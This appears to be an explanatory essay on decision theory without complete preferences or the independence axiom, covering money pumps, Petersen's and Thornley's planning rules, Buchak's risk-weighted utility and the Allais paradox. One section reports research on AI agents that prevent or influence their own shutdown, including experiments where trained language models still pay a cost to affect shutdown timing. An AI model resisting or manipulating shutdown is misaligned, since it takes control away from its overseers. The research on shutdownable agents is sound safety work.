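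Independence holds for the same reason as for the agent that puts survival first, but continuity fails in its usual form. Suppose there is also a dream job that scores 20 on both love and money, and a terrible job that scores zero on both. She prefers the dream job to music and music to the terrible job, so the usual axiom requires some gamble between the two extremes to be exactly as good as music. A gamble with probability p of the dream job is worth 20p on both functions, while music is worth 4 on one and 6 on the other. She prefers music when p is 0.2 or less and the gamble when p is 0.3 or more. In between she doesn't rank them, so no value of p makes her indifferent.

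Dubra and his co-authors therefore use a different version of continuity. If each lottery in one converging sequence is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in another, then the limit of the first sequence is at least as good as the limit of the second. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that another version, mixture continuity, guarantees a set of utility functions when the space of lotteries has countable dimension, but not when the dimension is uncountable.

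Philosophers also disagree about how these agents should treat risk. Suppose a coin toss has put a contract for career A in one envelope and a contract for career B in the other, and someone then adds a pound to the left envelope. Both envelopes offer an even chance of A or B, but the left also contains a pound. Independence and transitivity together require the graduate to prefer the left. Yet whichever way the coin fell, she doesn't rank the contents of the right envelope below those of the left, because an extra pound doesn't make her prefer one career to the other. Some philosophers conclude that she may take either envelope.

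Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she has to prefer the left envelope, since it gives her the same chances as the other envelope, but of things she prefers. If they are wrong, some reasonable agents with gaps in their preferences also violate independence or transitivity, and no set of utility functions describes them.

### Two swaps that leave the agent worse off

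The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the money pump against completeness in 1997. The graduate holds an offer of A and knows beforehand about two swaps that a trader will propose. The trader first invites her to swap A for B, and she may accept because she doesn't prefer A to B. The trader then invites her to swap B for A−, and again she may accept. She ends up with A− when she could have kept A.

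The agent with cyclic preferences paid the trader because it preferred each trade to refusing. The graduate's preferences allow the swaps that lead to a loss but never require them, so she could refuse either swap without acting against any of her preferences.

She could adopt a rule of swapping only for something she prefers. That protects her from this trader, but she can still miss a better job. Suppose another trader offers her B for A, and then A+, a slightly better-paid accountancy job than A, for B. She refuses the first swap, so she keeps A and misses A+.

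Thornley proposes a different policy, under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, the graduate therefore refuses A−. Thornley also proves that an agent that looks ahead and has transitive preferences never has to act against those preferences to follow the policy. Suppose the agent has passed up A and now faces B and C. B is worse than A, so the policy rules it out and the agent must take C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then both would be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

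To deal with the trader who offers A+, the agent also applies the policy to future options. It discards any sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well on every utility function and better on at least one, then picks arbitrarily among the rest. It therefore never ends up with A when it foresees that it could have A+.

Sami Petersen turned this idea into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His agents don't even need transitive preferences, as long as no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference. This is enough to ensure that their preferences never compel them to take a sure loss, even if they don't look ahead. To rule out accidental losses as well, Petersen has the agent compare whole plans in two steps:

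1. It discards any plan still available that is worse than another, along with any plan it finds exactly as good as a discarded one.
2. Among the plans that remain, it avoids any that was worse than another such plan at an earlier point.

An agent that follows this rule never carries out a plan that is worse than another it could have followed from the start. The proof covers all finite decision trees, including those with chance events. If the probabilities depend on the agent's plans, as when somebody predicts its choices, the agent must also reason backwards from its last decision. Reasoning backwards isn't enough by itself, because the agent then compares only the options at each decision and can overlook what it gave up earlier.

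### Whether the past should matter

These policies make choices depend on history. Suppose two graduates each have to choose between B and A−. One turned down A last week, and the other was never offered it. They have the same preferences and options, but the first has to refuse A−, while the second may take it. This violates separability, and a critic can fairly ask why a job that is no longer on offer should affect what the first graduate does now.

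The objection is weaker here than it is against cyclic preferences. To avoid a loss, the cyclic agent has to refuse something it prefers because of a plan it made earlier. The graduate uses her history only to choose between B and A−, which her preferences leave unranked. She would otherwise have to pick arbitrarily, and remembering A gives her a reason to pick B.

Surprises are more of a problem for Thornley's policy. If the graduate gives up A for B and the orchestra then unexpectedly goes bankrupt, she may have to choose between A− and unemployment. Read literally, the policy forbids A− because it is worse than a job she turned down. Petersen's rule avoids this because its first step discards unemployment as worse than A−, and past choices matter only in choosing among the plans that remain. Under either rule, the agent has to remember what it has turned down, or the trader can get it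 to swap A for B and then B for A−.

### A committee that trades its vetoes

In 2019 Wentworth suggested thinking of an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee where every member has a veto. Suppose a committee of two is choosing a pizza, and one member wants pepperoni while the other wants mushrooms. Both agree to replace plain cheese with either topping, but neither will let the other's topping replace their own. Such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options, though it may need many members. It resembles the set of utility functions, with one function for each member, except that Wentworth's committee keeps whatever it has when its members disagree, and therefore loses to the trader who offers A+.

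Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, persuaded Wentworth that such a committee wouldn't last, and published a version of their conversation as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth and Lorell then developed the argument in *Why Not Subagents*.

John and David imagine sharing a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. In between, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Three times, someone offers to replace their pizza with a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer it. John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

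Before the offers begin, John and David sign a contract. John agrees to let anchovy replace mushroom, and David agrees to let pepperoni replace anchovy. This completes their joint ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If David's concession would come up much more often than John's, they can balance their concessions by randomising. Suppose that in a hundred evenings John would block anchovy ten times and David would block pepperoni twenty times. John gives up his veto for certain, and David tosses a coin once to decide whether to give up his. Leaving further trades aside, the expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, ten mushroom pizzas become pepperoni on average, and both expect to gain.

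A committee can use the same trick whenever it prefers one option to another and doesn't rank a third against either. This pattern defines a preferential gap, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps have an incentive to remove them.

The argument needs several assumptions, most of which the essay acknowledges. The members must agree on how likely the various offers are, or there may be no contract that suits them both. They must also be able to bind themselves and to settle on one of the many contracts that would benefit them. A stranger assumption is that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the next offer when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell think this could describe a short-sighted system whose preferences a designer, or evolution, optimised in advance.

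Thornley objects that an agent that looks ahead doesn't need the contract. If it knows that pepperoni is coming, it accepts the anchovy. An agent that doesn't look ahead never notices what it has missed, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth replies that an agent might plan ahead without knowing which offers will come.

Thornley answers by treating the uncertain offers as part of a lottery. Suppose the graduate can keep A, or take B with a 50% chance of later being offered A+, which scores 11 for money. If she would accept A+, taking B is worth 5.3 when money counts more and 5.2 when love counts more, while keeping A is worth 6 and 4. She doesn't rank the two plans, so keeping A isn't a mistake.

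Another commenter thought it was, because taking B leads either to something better than A or to something she doesn't rank below it. But preferring options on that basis produces a cycle. B would be better than an even chance of B− or A+, which would be better than A. A would be better than an even chance of A− or B+, which would be better than B.

Even a designer who sets the agent's preferences in advance needs to know something about the offers the agent will get. Suppose that in half the cases, choosing B over A brings an offer of A+, and in the other half, choosing A over B brings an offer of B+. A short-sighted agent misses the improvement half the time, whether it always picks A, always picks B or tosses a coin. The contract argument is therefore a good objection to a committee that blocks every swap one member dislikes, but it doesn't show that the underlying preferences are the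 problem.

### Whether careful planning closes the gaps

Wentworth raised a more general worry in reply to Petersen. An agent that follows Petersen's rule picks one acceptable plan before it acts, and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan.

Petersen calls this kind of closing "trammelling" and denies that it happens here. He imagines a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but it was free to go either way, and its first step doesn't mean that it always preferred hay. Wentworth replied that, for practical purposes, he cares about what the agent does rather than what it was once free to do.

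The career scores show that Wentworth has a point. Suppose the graduate takes jobs by the day and adds up her points. On Monday she can do accountancy for 11 points of money or play music for 10 points of love, and on Tuesday accountancy pays only 10. If she plays music on Monday and does accountancy on Tuesday, she gets 10 points of each. The reverse order gives her 10 for love and 11 for money, which is better on both functions. Each choice is acceptable alone, but together they form a dominated plan. To avoid it, she has to act as if she had a consistent exchange rate between love and money.

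If an agent with several utility functions foresees its whole life and can randomise, any plan that no other plan beats on every function is best for some weighted average of those functions. This is Wald's complete class theorem again, with utility functions in place of states of the world. An observer who watches one such life can therefore describe the agent as an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

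The observer can't predict which utility function will fit the agent's choices. Two identical agents can settle on different rates of exchange, and neither would give up anything to have the other's. If the graduate's life could be restarted in different circumstances, she would choose A over B in one life, B over A+ in another, and A+ over A whenever those were her only options. No utility function fits all three choices. She is therefore an exception to expected utility theory in how she would act across possible situations, though perhaps not within any one life that she plans from beginning to end.

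Petersen also has results for agents that face unexpected decisions or outcomes. If new decisions arise but the set of final outcomes stays the same, the agent's choice remains just as arbitrary. New outcomes can make it less arbitrary, but there is a limit if the outcomes fall into groups, where the agent can compare any two outcomes within a group and none across groups. If its preferences are also transitive and there are no chance events, its choice always stays arbitrary among at least as many outcomes as there are groups. These are roughly the best outcome in each group.

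### Agents with no preference about when they are shut down

Thornley's interest in gaps comes from the AI safety problem that an AI system with goals might stop people from switching it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out one of Thornley's theorems, about an agent that can affect how likely someone is to press a shutdown button. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences and doesn't care for its own sake whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody does, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

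An agent with complete preferences leaves its shutdown button alone only if it is exactly indifferent between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, and even the slightest improvement to either option would make it prefer that one. An agent with a preferential gap between two options still prefers neither when one is slightly improved, so Thornley proposed building AI systems with such a gap between earlier and later shutdown.

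Thorstad thinks some natural solutions give up the assumption about tampering instead. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. The dog's preference depends on the request, and an AI system's willingness to keep running might depend on a request in the same way.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes an agent with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything the agent does before shutdown. The agent prefers a day in which it earns £10 to a day in which it earns £5, but it doesn't rank any trajectory that lasts a day against any that lasts an hour.

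POST alone doesn't stop the agent from interfering with the button. Suppose it can spend £1 to raise its chance of running all day from 20% to 90%. Some utility functions that fit its preferences assign a long run much higher utility than a short one, and others assign it lower utility. Paying raises expected utility under the first kind and lowers it under the second, so the agent may pay. Thornley adds further conditions and proves that an agent that meets them maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of run is. This agent doesn't pay, because spending £1 leaves it £1 poorer whether its run is short or long.

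Such an agent can break independence as well as completeness. Imagine one that adds its expected earnings in a short run to its expected earnings in a long run:

- Plan P earns nothing in a short run and £10 in a long one, for a total of 10.
- Plan Q earns £8 in a short run and £1 in a long one, for a total of 9.

The agent prefers P to Q, and both plans have a 90% chance of a short run. If each plan is mixed half and half with a lottery that earns nothing and has a 90% chance of a long run, the agent prefers the mixture with Q. That mixture has expected earnings of £7.20 if the run is short and 10p if it is long, compared with £0 and £1 for the mixture with P.

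*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives a different argument for incomplete preferences. It models shutdown as a game in which an AI system tries to satisfy a human's preferences. Every act has two parts, whether to shut down and what else to do, and preferences about either part should not depend on preferences about the other.

In the first experiments, reported in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained very simple agents to collect coins on small grids, where the agents could press a button to delay shutdown. Each agent played the same grid repeatedly, and its reward shrank whenever it chose a run length it had already chosen. The agents learned to vary how long they ran and still collect as much as possible in the time they had, which was the way to earn the most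 reward overall.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied this reward to larger agents trained by reinforcement learning and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then put the language models in an unfamiliar setting, where they could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened. As Cullen and colleagues report, the training roughly halved the average probability that they would do so:

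| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The lower row shows near-complete success for models that always pick their most likely answer. But a model that samples its answers, as language models usually do, would still give something up to influence shutdown about a quarter of the time, which a neutral agent would never do.

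It is also debatable whether these agents have gaps at all. An agent that chooses lengths at random may be indifferent between them, unless it still chooses at random when one length offers a little more. And since the reward depends on which lengths the agent chose before, the agent could be described as an ordinary maximiser of expected reward over the whole series of runs. It has a gap only if outcomes are defined as what happens within a single run.

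Thorstad objects that such solutions carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make AI systems perform worse. In the 2026 experiments, the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with an ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm. But that score measures how well an agent does given how long it runs, so it leaves out what users lose when an agent won't give up anything to keep itself running long enough to finish the job.

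## An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes

The best-known challenge to independence is a pair of choices that Allais devised in 1952 and published the next year. Suppose someone holds one of 100 lottery tickets, without knowing which. The first choice is between £1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million.

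| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1m for certain | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| 89/10/1 gamble | £0 | £5m | £1m |
| 11% chance of £1m | £1m | £1m | £0 |
| 10% chance of £5m | £0 | £5m | £0 |

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance in the second, and they have a reason. In the first choice, gambling means giving up a guaranteed fortune. In the second, they will probably get nothing either way, so they may as well accept slightly worse odds for a much bigger prize.

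In each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever option the agent takes. On the other eleven tickets, both choices are between £1 million for certain and a lottery that pays £5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. The two choices differ only in what tickets 12–100 pay, which is £1 million in the first and nothing in the second. For an agent that satisfies independence, this difference can't affect which option is better.

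No utility function fits both of the usual answers. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, taking the certain million requires 0.11·u(£1m) > 0.10·u(£5m), since the 89% chance of a million cancels out. Taking the 10% chance in the second choice requires 0.11·u(£1m) < 0.10·u(£5m).

Mongin argues in *The Allais paradox* that Allais meant the example as a claim about how a rational person may choose. Economists mostly came to treat it as evidence about how people actually choose. Allais presented his view at a conference in Paris where Leonard Savage and Paul Samuelson were defending expected utility. He wrote that very prudent people would make these choices, with stakes of 100 and 500 million francs. Mongin thinks Allais wanted to find people who were rational by some independent test and then see what they chose. A few of Allais's followers tried this in the 1970s, recording their subjects'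 reasons as well as their choices.

Experiments like that can show that sensible people violate independence after reflection. But these people can make mistakes even after reflection, so a defender of the Allais choices needs to explain what they are doing and why it is reasonable.

### Scoring a gamble from the bottom up

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, gives such an account. Her agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and works upwards, adding each improvement in turn. An expected utility maximiser can do the same, multiplying each improvement by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak's agent multiplies it by a function r of that probability:

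REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes from worst to best, and pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The formula gives the gamble's risk-weighted expected utility, or REU. The risk function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, REU is ordinary expected utility.

Suppose r(p) = p², and the agent values every pound equally. A coin toss that pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails is then worth 0.5² × 100 = £25 to it. This agent values any gamble at the average amount it would receive if the gamble were played twice, independently, and it got the worse of the two results. For the coin toss, the worse result is £100 only if both tosses come up heads, which happens a quarter of the time.

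Now give nothing, £1 million and £5 million utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The 89/10/1 gamble offers a 99% chance of at least a million and a 10% chance of the further improvement to five, so it scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. The scores for all four options are:

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| £1m for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 89/10/1 gamble | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of £1m | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
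| 10% chance of £5m | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

The risk-weighted agent takes the certain million and then the 10% chance, as Allais said a prudent person would. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities takes the riskier option both times. The difference comes from ticket 1. In the first choice, making ticket 1 pay a million raises the chance of getting at least a million from 99% to 100%, which is worth 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199. In the second, it raises the chance of winning anything from 10% to 11%, which is worth only 0.0021. Whenever an agent gives more weight to the step from 99% to 100% than to the step from 10% to 11%, some utilities produce the Allais pattern.

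If r is 0 for every probability below 1, the agent considers only the worst outcome, and if r is 1 for every probability above 0, it considers only the best. An agent whose risk curve lies below the diagonal, like p², is cautious, while one whose curve lies above it favours long shots.

It matters that r applies to the chance of doing *at least* as well as a given outcome. If the agent instead squared the probability of each outcome separately, a certain £100 would score 100, but an even chance of £100 or £101 would score 25 + 25.25 = 50.25, even though it can't turn out worse than the certain £100. Buchak's formula gives the gamble 100.25. As she points out, raising the chance of a better outcome never lowers a gamble's score under her formula, and always raises it if r is strictly increasing.

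Economists had discovered formulas of this kind, called rank-dependent, around the 1980s. John Quiggin's anticipated utility of 1982 is formally the same as Buchak's theory, but takes probabilities as given, while hers derives them from the agent's preferences. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory belongs to the same family. It aims to describe how people choose, whether or not they choose well. Buchak goes further and claims that an agent that follows her formula can be fully rational.

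### Independence among gambles that order the states alike

Buchak's agent has complete and transitive preferences. It gives up independence but keeps a restricted version of it, which her own example of a coin toss brings out. Suppose the agent is indifferent between these two gambles:

- $10 on heads and $150 on tails
- nothing on heads and $170 on tails

For this agent, an extra $10 on heads makes up for losing $20 on tails. This is still true if both heads payments are $100 higher, or if both tails payments are $100 lower. But if we make both changes, the agent prefers $100 on heads and $70 on tails to $110 on heads and $50 on tails.

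An agent that values every dollar equally and has r(½) = ⅓ has these preferences. It gives two thirds of the weight to whichever side of the coin pays less. When heads pays less, an extra $10 on heads is worth as much to the agent as an extra $20 on tails. In the last comparison, tails pays less instead, and the two gambles score 80 and 70.

Expected utility theory requires the exchange rate to stay the same across all gambles. Buchak's axiom, which she takes from Veronika Köbberling and Peter Wakker, requires this only among comonotonic gambles, meaning that no state is better than another under one gamble and worse under a second. The Allais options are not all comonotonic. Ticket 1 is worse than ticket 50 in the 89/10/1 gamble but better than ticket 50 in the 11% chance of a million, so the restricted axiom has no bearing on whether the agent may switch.

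Another of Buchak's axioms rules out the possibility that such an agent is simply a pessimist who thinks heads becomes more likely when heads would be bad news. It requires that if the agent would rather have the better prize depend on one event than on another, it keeps that preference whatever the prizes are and whatever happens if neither event occurs. The agent's preferences then determine a single stable set of probabilities, a single risk function, and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit. So this exception to expected utility also has its own representation theorem, which separates what the agent believes from how much it minds a bad result.

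### Whether caution is the agent's own affair

Buchak's positive argument starts from the idea that decision theory is about taking suitable means to one's ends. Everyone agrees that the ends are up to the agent and that agents can differ in their beliefs about the results of their actions. Suppose two people want money equally and agree about all the odds, but one prefers a moderate sum for certain and the other prefers a small chance of a large sum. Buchak thinks their desires and beliefs don't settle who is right, because each person must still decide how to pursue the general aim of getting more money. Expected utility theory allows only one answer, r(p) = p, and she sees no more reason for rationality to require this than to require a particular utility function.

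Expected utility theory can accommodate caution differently, by supposing that extra money matters less the more one has. Buchak thinks that this fails to distinguish two kinds of people. Suppose Alice and Bob both prefer $50 to a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing.

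Attributing Bob's caution to his utility function has odd consequences at higher stakes. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if an expected utility maximiser with such a flattening utility function would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth, it must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum. A risk-weighted agent doesn't have this problem. If it values every dollar equally and r(½) = 0.45, it refuses the small bet, which scores −100 + 0.45 × 210 = −5.5, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning more than about $1,222.

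Buchak's argument is more persuasive against the view that utilities and probabilities obviously settle the matter than as a positive defence of caution. She compares the agent's possible futures to people in a society, where we might take $20 from the best-off to give $10 to the worst-off but not the other way round. In a society, though, the worst-off person exists and has to live with the result. Only one of the agent's possible futures will happen, and the cautious agent gives the bad ones more weight than their probabilities alone would. The two sides disagree about whether this extra weight is a bias or a legitimate preference, and the comparison can't settle that.

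Some people who share Buchak's starting point also object to her theory. *Rational risk-aversion* (2024) argues that a good theory should let an agent be careful with millions and relaxed with loose change, which a single risk function doesn't allow. It also argues that Buchak's agent wrongly violates betweenness, the condition that someone indifferent between two options is also indifferent to randomising over them.

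### Regret as part of the outcome

Thornley's answer to Allais was that winning nothing with bitter disappointment is a different outcome from just winning nothing. How much worse it has to be to justify choosing the sure £1 million depends on the other utilities. Suppose that just winning nothing has utility 0, £1 million has utility 1 and £5 million has utility 2. The 89/10/1 gamble then has an expected utility 0.09 higher than the sure £1 million before we count regret. Regret occurs only 1% of the time, so it has to be more than nine times as bad as £1 million is good. But if the utility of £5 million is only slightly above 1.1, mild regret is enough.

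So this account is believable for some people who make the Allais choices and far-fetched for others. Richard Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. In an earlier blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality II* (2014), he accepted her view of which preferences are rational but rejected her account of how the attitudes behind them combine. This kind of dispute is mostly about what goes on inside the agent, since both sides allow it to behave in the same way.

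Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson have developed more systematic versions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. In one, the agent also has desires about what would have happened if it had chosen differently. It can dislike "I got nothing, and I would have been certain of a million" more than "I got nothing, and I might have got nothing anyway". In another, the agent cares about the chances themselves, so having had a 50% chance of £100 can matter to it even after it learns whether it won.

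These theories are more disciplined than inventing a new outcome whenever a choice looks odd, but they still describe an agent with more complicated desires than Bob's. If outcomes are fixed as amounts of money, we can't use regret to explain the Allais choices, and an agent that makes them is an exception to expected utility theory.

### Many small gambles

A different objection grants that the agent's rule is distinct from expected utility, and holds that the difference largely vanishes over a lifetime. Take the agent with r(p) = p² that values every pound equally, and offer it a coin toss to win £200 or lose £100. It refuses, because −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −£25. If it considers several independent tosses as a package, its view changes:

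| Tosses in the package | Average total winnings | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50 | −£25 |
| 2 | £100 | −£12.50 |
| 3 | £150 | £9.38 |
| 100 | £5,000 | about £4,155 |

The average total grows in proportion to the number of tosses, but its spread grows only with the square root of that number. With a hundred tosses, the agent values each toss at over £41, close to the average of £50. An agent that considers its life as a whole and faces many modest, independent risks will therefore treat most of them much as an expected utility maximiser would.

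The agent may reply that it looks at each gamble separately, but this policy can lead it to choose a dominated plan. Suppose it can bet on heads at the odds above, and can also bet on tails at the same odds on the same toss. It refuses both bets, although taking both would have given it £100 for certain. And if the agent groups its gambles only some of the time, r no longer describes a steady attitude to risk, because the agent accepts three tosses as a package and refuses the same three when they are offered one by one.

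This also weakens Buchak's use of Rabin's theorem. The risk-weighted agent refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 if the rest of its wealth is certain, but hardly anyone's wealth is certain. Suppose r(p) = p² again, and the agent's other income follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000. If the bet is independent of that income, the extra spread reduces the bet's value to the agent by about 31 cents, against an average gain of $5, so the agent should accept. It can refuse only by ignoring most of the money it will end up with.

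The objection doesn't apply to the Allais choices, however, because a million pounds is so much larger than the ordinary ups and downs of most people's finances that including these barely changes the comparison. It also doesn't apply to risks that go wrong together. If a hundred of the £200 bets all depend on the same coin toss, they are as bad, per pound staked, as a single bet. The agent therefore still departs from expected utility on a few large choices, or on many choices that share the same danger, and stays close to it the rest of the time. This exception is narrower than the formula suggests, but it covers most of the decisions for which people want a theory of caution.

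### A rule that advises against its own use

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, thinks that examples like the two bets on one coin prove less than they seem to. They show that a rule does badly in one sequence of choices, but it might do well enough in others to make up for this. We need a decision rule to weigh the good cases against the bad, and using a rival rule would be unfair. So he proposes using the rule itself, to test whether an agent who applied it to the choice of which rule to follow would find it acceptable.

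For risk-weighted agents, the answer is sometimes no. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) shows this with the numbers from the Allais choices. Suppose an agent may get a chance to invest in a company that has a 1 in 11 chance of going bust. A safe investment pays £1 million regardless. A risky one pays £5 million if the company survives and nothing if it doesn't. If r(p) = p² and the utilities of nothing, £1 million and £5 million are 0, 1 and 2, the safe investment scores 1 and the risky one scores 2 × (10/11)² = 1.65, so the agent would take the risky one.

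Suppose the agent has to leave instructions with its stockbroker in advance. There is an 11% chance that the investments will be on offer, and otherwise the agent gets £1 million. Telling the broker to take the risky investment gives the agent an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. This is Allais's gamble, which scores 0.9901. Telling the broker to take the safe investment guarantees £1 million and scores 1. The agent therefore tells the broker to take the safe investment, even though it would take the risky one if it were choosing for itself once the investments were on offer.

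Choosing different utilities doesn't avoid the problem. Some agents would pick the safe investment when faced with the choice. If such an agent gets nothing when the investments aren't on offer, its instructions amount to Allais's second choice, and it runs into the reverse conflict. If an agent is indifferent between the investments, adding a pound to the risky one restores the conflict, assuming some continuity in its preferences. Pettigrew and colleagues show that any violation of independence leads to a case like this.

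Expected utility maximisers don't have the problem, at least when their choice of strategy doesn't affect the situations they will face. The expected utility of a set of instructions is the average expected utility of the options it picks across the possible situations, so picking the best option in every situation gives the best set of instructions.

Pettigrew and colleagues argue that it counts against a rule if it sometimes recommends another. If the rule were correct, any strategy it forbids would be impermissible. Following the rule is one of the strategies it forbids, so it would be wrong to follow the correct rule, which seems absurd. Their argument assumes that the rule applies to choices of strategy as well as to ordinary choices, that the agent's probabilities for the company's fate stay the same when it learns what is on offer, and that a correct rule can never forbid its own use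 when using it is free and goes smoothly.

Buchak's formula takes only utilities, probabilities and a risk function, and the choice of instructions supplies all three. A defender could therefore not very convincingly deny that the rule was meant for choosing strategies.

The agent could also avoid the conflict by changing its probabilities. If hearing that the investments are on offer made it more worried about the company, its later choice would agree with its instructions. In the example above, it would have to raise the probability of bankruptcy from 9% to more than 29%, although the offer is no evidence about the company. Some standard arguments against doing this assume expected utility, so they don't quite rule out this defence, but Pettigrew and colleagues fairly call changing the probabilities this way a significant bullet to bite.

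A better reply is that the 11% and 89% are contrived. Real agents are uncertain about a wide range of future decisions, and averaging over all of them might remove the conflict. Pettigrew and colleagues checked this for choices between two options with two possible states. They tried risk functions from p^0.5 to p², leaving out p itself, and several smooth distributions over the utilities that the options might have. In every case the agent preferred some strategy that its own rule excludes, and at least one such strategy used a slightly different risk function. They have no general theorem, though, and an agent that is certain which decision it will face always approves of its own rule. The results make it hard to blame the conflict on contrived numbers, but they don't show that every plausible agent has it.

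The absurdity argument also has a weakness, because expected utility maximisers sometimes wish they had another rule too. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a smaller sum beside it. An accurate predictor has put a fortune in the box only if it expected the agent to take the box alone. Causal decision theorists, who count only what an act brings about, advise taking both, since the prediction is already made. But they would also advise paying, before the prediction, for a pill that makes one take only the closed box. Pettigrew and colleagues reply that the pill causes the agent to face a better decision later, whereas the investor's instructions make no difference to what is on offer. This distinction is real, and it makes the investor's case more embarrassing. But it limits the test to rules that recommend against themselves when the instructions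 don't change what is on offer, and there the test comes very close to requiring independence. Someone who rejects independence because the million on the other 89 tickets matters may say that it matters to the instructions for the same reason.

Such a person can't easily explain changing their mind once the offer arrives. The same reversal is behind the money pump against independence and cases where the agent would rather not receive free information. In all of them, the agent chooses the plan it likes best, learns something it had fully allowed for, and then wants to do something else. It could avoid the conflict by following the instructions it would have given its broker.

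## An agent that carries out a plan chosen in advance

The investor would tell the stockbroker one thing and then want another when the offer came. Agents that violate independence face this kind of conflict between an earlier plan and a later preference, and someone who knows their preferences can profit from it. Whether the agents lose anything depends on how they handle the conflict.

*Money-Pump Arguments* has an example of such preferences. A contestant prefers $1 million for certain to a coin toss for $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk going home with nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she may well get nothing either way and $3 million is the bigger prize.

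Suppose she plays in two stages. She has a two-in-three chance of getting through the first stage, and otherwise goes home with nothing. If she gets through, she can choose either the million or the coin toss. Before the game starts, choosing the million gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million and choosing the coin toss gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million, so she plans to take the coin toss. Once she is through, the million is certain and she wants that instead, even though she made her plan for exactly this situation.

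She violates independence because she prefers the million to the coin toss, but reverses that preference when the same one-in-three chance of nothing is added to both.

### How a seller profits

Suppose the contestant's prize for getting through is the million. Before the first stage, a seller offers to change it to the coin toss for a dollar, and she accepts. If she gets through, he offers to change it back for another dollar, and she accepts again, so she has paid two dollars for the prize she started with. If she fails the first stage, she has paid a dollar for nothing. Decision theorists call her naive, because she picks the plan she likes best without asking whether she will carry it out.

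A sophisticated contestant predicts what she will want later and plans around it. She sees that she would change the prize back, so she turns down the first offer and keeps her dollar.

She still loses money to the pump in *Money-Pump Arguments*. This time her prize is the coin toss. If she gets through, the seller will offer to swap it for the million at no charge, but he will agree not to make that offer if she pays him a dollar now. She knows that if she doesn't pay, she will accept the swap, which gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million as things stand now. She pays because she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million, less a dollar. But she could have declined both offers and kept the same lottery for free, so she is a dollar worse off however the game turns out. Thornley had this dominated plan in mind when he objected to *On The Independence Axiom* in 2026.

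The same scheme works on the risk-weighted investor, with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose it holds a certain £1 million, and there is an 11% chance that a seller will offer to exchange this for the risky investment. The investor knows that it would accept, so it now faces Allais's gamble, which scores 0.9901, compared with 1 for the certain million. If it values every pound up to a million equally, it will pay almost £9,900 to prevent the offer, even though it could decline.

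To conclude that such preferences are irrational, *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on six premises:

- Backward induction: at any point the agent can reach without an irrational choice, it predicts its later rational choices and acts on the prediction.
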